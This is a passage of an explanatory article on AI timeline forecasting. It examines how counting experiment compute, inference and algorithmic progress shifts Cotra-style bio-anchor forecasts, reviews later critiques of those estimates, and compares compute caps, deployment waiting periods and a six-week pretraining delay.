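That is already 30 times the computation used for the training run. If the developer cut training to 10^27 FLOP and each copy then needed 14 times as much computation to run, it would save 9 × 10^27 FLOP on training but use an extra 4 × 10^30 FLOP every year running the copies. Heavy reasoning can make the first demonstration possible sooner, but for a million copies, longer training requires much less computation overall.

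Developers also run models to improve other models. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes this use inside a lab from use by customers. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, for example, had 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers before anyone outside the company could use it. Forecasts should count that computation with training in the first system's total.

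Developers can't spread the computation for customers' answers as they can with training, because each new answer takes more. Epoch AI accepts this but argues that the burden may not remain so large, since the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. In November 2026, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work than GPT-6 Astra, which was less than three months old, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures quoted by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

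Reducing the compute needed for each answer has not freed many chips for research so far, because people and agents keep asking for more answers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. A developer short of chips has to choose between serving customers now and training the next model sooner, although it may also use the customers' payments to buy chips for the next run.

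## How the choice of accounting moves a forecast date

A forecaster who adds experiments to a training run, or replaces the computation in a human lifetime with the computation in evolution, changes the estimated requirement by some number of orders of magnitude. How far this moves the forecast date depends on how quickly developers get more computation and learn to use it better. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by one year if these combined gains reach a factor of ten every year, and by four years if they take four years to reach it.

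Effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, combines both kinds of improvement. If h is the yearly growth in physical computation and a is the yearly gain from algorithms:

effective compute after t years = starting compute × (h × a)^t

years to reach a target = log(target ÷ starting compute) ÷ log(h × a)

Algorithmic gains come from the outer loop, in which researchers test many ideas and keep the few that work. The next training run then needs less computation.

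### Paying twice for one search

Cotra's forecast lowers every training requirement year by year, so it includes the results of researchers' search for better algorithms but not the computation their experiments use. The computation to add is what those experiments actually used, because they produced the observed rate of progress. At OpenAI's 2024 multiplier of 10, this adds one order of magnitude. Adding evolution's 10^41 FLOP instead, to account for finding the algorithm, would overlook the forecast's assumption that researchers are already finding better ones.

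For example, suppose a model needs 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods and algorithms improve threefold a year. After ten years the requirement has fallen by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Including experiments raises it to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the forecaster adds evolution's total instead, the requirement is 10^41 FLOP, and the ten years of progress make no visible difference. That total includes the compute for a search from scratch, even though researchers have already spent ten years improving the algorithms.

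Lowering the evolution total itself each year means assuming that developers would run an evolution-like search and that better methods would make this search more efficient, so it isn't double counting.

Counting search separately can also be right when the measured trend doesn't cover the discovery that is needed. Cotra distinguished steady improvements from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible. Researchers measure steady improvements by how much less computation a new method needs to match an old result, which they can't do for an ability that no system has. If Byrnes is right that advanced AI needs a learning algorithm nobody has invented, the measured trend may be of little use for predicting when someone will find it. The forecaster should then add the computation for the remaining search, which could be far less than evolution's. Byrnes guesses that tuning such an algorithm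 would take 10 to 100 full runs, which adds only one or two orders of magnitude.

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake by assuming that a company puts nearly all its chips into one enormous training run for several years while its algorithms keep improving threefold a year. The forecast then includes the benefits of experiments that the company no longer has the chips to run.

### How Cotra's growth rates fared

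In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared Cotra's inputs with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson had updated Cotra's forecast to account for AI systems speeding up AI research.

| Yearly growth | Expected by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
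|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in a training run | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Gain from algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected gain from algorithms. The last column doesn't multiply out exactly because of rounding.)

Cotra and Davidson expected *effective* compute, which includes better algorithms, to grow 3.6 times a year. In Epoch AI's data, *physical* compute alone grew 3.6 times a year, and better algorithms multiplied that by another 3.0. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about three each year, which compounds to about 230 over five years, although a reader who confuses the two measures could think it was exactly right.

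Roughly three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from algorithms. Alexander adds that Cotra and Davidson had not allowed for companies running their chips for longer on each model.

Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the forecast. The main evidence was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a leading network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and across all of them the computation needed halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because image classification has a clear test score that many researchers try to improve directly. Nobody can yet measure progress on transformative AI that way, and transformative AI might require advances on several partly separate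 problems.

These arguments were reasonable, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, later research found that the rate of progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little room for improvement, while the most advanced AI systems could still improve a lot. If Cotra had kept the 16-month figure, her forecast would have had effective compute growing by a factor of about 4.7 a year instead of 3.6.

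When Davidson added AI-assisted research, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. Alexander reports that Crox then reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates and got 2030. Correcting the growth rates therefore moved the date by 13 years, three more than adding the feedback loop from AI-assisted research.

The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out early on that the algorithm forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Hobbhahn objected in 2022 that the forecast was overconfident because it used fixed values for important rates instead of ranges. Cotra's model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median date forecasters now favour.

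### From orders of magnitude to years

The next table starts from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and applies each growth rate without change. It illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. The targets are the medians in Cotra's report, which all assume 2020 methods.

| Target | FLOP | Years after 2020 at 3.6 times a year | Years after 2020 at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
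| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 18.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 | 26.1 | 14.1 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 31.5 | 17.0 |

For the genome anchor, the target is 10^10 times the starting point. At the slower growth rate of 3.6 times per year, reaching it takes 10 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = 10 ÷ 0.556 = 18.0 years.

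The same method converts a change in accounting into years.

| Change in accounting | Orders of magnitude | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 4 for experiments, as at MiniMax | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Multiply by 10 for experiments, as at OpenAI | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Allow 100 full runs, the top of Byrnes's guess | 2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Replace the genome estimate with evolution's total | 7.5 | 13.5 | 7.3 |

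The extra year or two for experiments applies to forecasts that start from total research compute. If the multiplier rises from 10 to 100 by the time of the decisive run, those forecasts have to allow for another factor of 10. The dates in the first table don't automatically need this correction, because GPT-3's figure and most of the targets are for final training runs.

Alexander argues that the choice of anchor mattered little, because the high and low estimates cancel and a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date as the full mixture. This is true of Cotra's weighted average, but the choice does matter to a forecaster who has to pick one hypothesis. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which moves the forecast date by 12.6 years at the slower rate and 6.8 at the faster.

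### Why the rates cannot stay constant

Money is the first limit. At the faster rate, algorithms would improve by a factor of about 10^8 in 17 years, but matching the evolution total would still take a physical run of roughly 8 × 10^32 FLOP. If computation cost a dollar per 10^17 FLOP in 2020, which is Cotra's figure, and its price halves every two and a half years, that run would cost around $70 trillion in 2037, more than twice what the American economy produces in a year. By the same calculation, the run for the genome anchor would cost about $50 billion. A developer could conceivably spend that much, but one with OpenAI's multiplier would also need a research budget of $500 billion.

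Cotra's forecast avoided such totals by capping spending at 1% of the largest economy. Once spending reaches the cap, it can only grow as fast as the economy. If we ignore that slow growth, only cheaper chips and better algorithms increase effective compute. With each halving the cost every two and a half years, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.74 a year. An accounting mistake that adds a factor of ten to the compute required then delays the date by more than four years, instead of 1.8 when growth is faster. The slower growth under the cap helps explain why Cotra's median was 2052 although the table reaches the genome target in 2038.

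Final training runs may also stop growing before budgets do. If their compute kept growing 3.6 times a year, in line with the trend, a typical leading run in 2026 would use 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26, according to Anthropic's chief architect. Anthropic's compute spending was still rising quickly. If developers use the extra chips for experiments, synthetic data and running models, a forecast based on the size of final runs will underestimate progress unless the forecaster raises its rate of algorithmic progress to compensate.

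Algorithmic progress could slow down as the easier ideas run out, or accelerate as AI systems do more of the research. If its pace doubled, so that a year brought a ninefold gain instead of a threefold one, effective compute would grow about 32 times a year and a tenfold error would move the forecast date by only eight months. Some recent evidence points towards acceleration. In November 2026 OpenAI published a graph of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a remarkable acceleration over roughly the past year.

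However, the rate depends on the measure. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning. A forecaster who calculates effective compute from loss alone will miss improvements from that stage. Test scores reflect those improvements, but a forecaster who uses them may count extra reinforcement learning compute as better algorithms.

### Objections to Alexander's review

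Alexander concludes that Cotra's method mostly worked but that one badly estimated input spoiled the result. In a comment highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph questioned another input, Cotra's estimate that machine learning in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one order of magnitude. Cotra based this estimate on comparisons such as those between kidneys and dialysis machines and between leaves and solar panels. Schneider-Joseph argued that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have produced a similar number 20 years earlier or later.

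This is a serious problem for a forecast that then subtracts algorithmic progress since 2020. If the comparison describes human engineering in general, nobody knows which year's algorithms it applies to, or when to start counting progress. With a threefold gain each year, starting five years too late makes the requirement 240 times too high. At the faster growth rate, that delays the date by 2.3 years, more than the correction for experiments does. Alexander had not heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

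Other critics rejected the idea that errors in a long estimate tend to cancel. If five rough guesses are each typically off by a factor of two in either direction, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But this works only if every guess is fairly good, and one guess with no real basis can ruin the product. Errors in growth rates are especially dangerous because they compound every year. Using an annual growth factor of 1.3 instead of 3.0 for algorithms produces an error of a little over a factor of two after one year, but about 4,300 after ten.

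The critics also thought Alexander had dismissed reasoning models too easily. One argued that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, although each earlier generation had used around a hundred times as much as the one before. On this view, longer reasoning on each question was the kind of rule change Yudkowsky had predicted. One reply was that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't grow for as long as training did. Either way, the gain from longer reasoning doesn't fit neatly into Cotra's equation. A forecaster who counts only training compute has to leave it out or call it algorithmic progress.

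### How newer models treat experiments and training

Many current forecasts start from what AI systems can do instead of from a biological total. The AI Futures Project considers METR's time-horizon trend, despite its flaws, the best single piece of evidence for when AI will automate coding. A forecaster using this trend estimates how long a task AI must be able to complete to automate coding, then extends the trend to that length. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Daniel Kokotajlo reduced his median estimate of the required length from three years to one, at an 80% success rate. If time horizons double every four months, that reduction brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

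This method doesn't need to count search separately. Past experiments, final runs and growing budgets all contributed to the trend, so adding experiments would count them twice. However, the trend alone can't show what would happen if a company halved its experiments but kept its final runs the same size.

Forecasters answer questions like that by simulating the research. In the simplest version, a lab has one pool of compute for improving its models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, moving chips from customers to safety research leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while moving them from capability research delays those dates. More detailed models, such as the one behind Greenblatt's rule, separate the chips that run experiments from those that run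 AI researchers.

Proposals to slow AI development act on different parts of these forecasting models. A cap on research compute leaves fewer chips for experiments, while a waiting period makes a company do its research with a somewhat older AI model. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine the immediate effect of a cap with the long-term effect of a waiting period.

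In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The cap would cut the share by a factor of 4.3. Under Greenblatt's rule, a cut of that size in experiment compute alone would slow software progress by almost half.

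### A training run delayed by six weeks

A training delay in late 2026 illustrates how much the choice of forecasting model matters. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and its alignment, but continued its other research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

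In a forecast like Cotra's, transformative AI arrives when somebody completes a large enough training run. If the postponed run were the decisive one, the date would move by the full six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling gives a median delay of only two to three days for dangerous capabilities, and thinks this is a slight underestimate.

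The main reason is that the search for algorithms (the outer loop) continues. Researchers can keep testing ideas with the models they already have, and the next training run can use whatever they find. A delay of two to three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks, so the modelled effect is about the same as slowing all research by 5% to 7% until January.

Continued research can recover some of the time lost by postponing a run. If algorithms improve threefold per year, they improve by about 13% in six weeks. A run that would have taken 120 days in November could then reach the same performance in about 106 days on the same chips, if researchers can apply the improvements in time. Chips reserved for pretraining can also do other work in the meantime. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round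 of pretraining and would now use the chips for post-training, as it might have done anyway.

The next table compares the postponed run with policies that would affect research directly. The estimates for waiting periods are Lifland's and assume that a company applies the wait to every new model. The estimate for the cap is Larsen and Dean's.

| Change | Modelled median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
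| 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research; 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months |
| Capabilities research limited to 15% of compute | About a year for an intelligence explosion (a rough estimate, not a stated median) |

A two-week wait therefore causes a longer delay than a six-week postponement, because it applies to every model and slows the research that leads to the next one. These delays accumulate, so the later milestone moves further. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found the same pattern for superintelligence using the project's latest takeoff model. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. They consider even these delays small, and explain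 that researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Dario Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate of two to three days, because Amodei is describing how far Anthropic could fall behind its competitors with its next model, while the estimate is for when dangerous capabilities arrive.

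The small estimate also depends on how much researchers can learn without the large run. If the next important improvement appears only in a very large model, postponing the run also postpones that discovery, and researchers could lose most of the six weeks.
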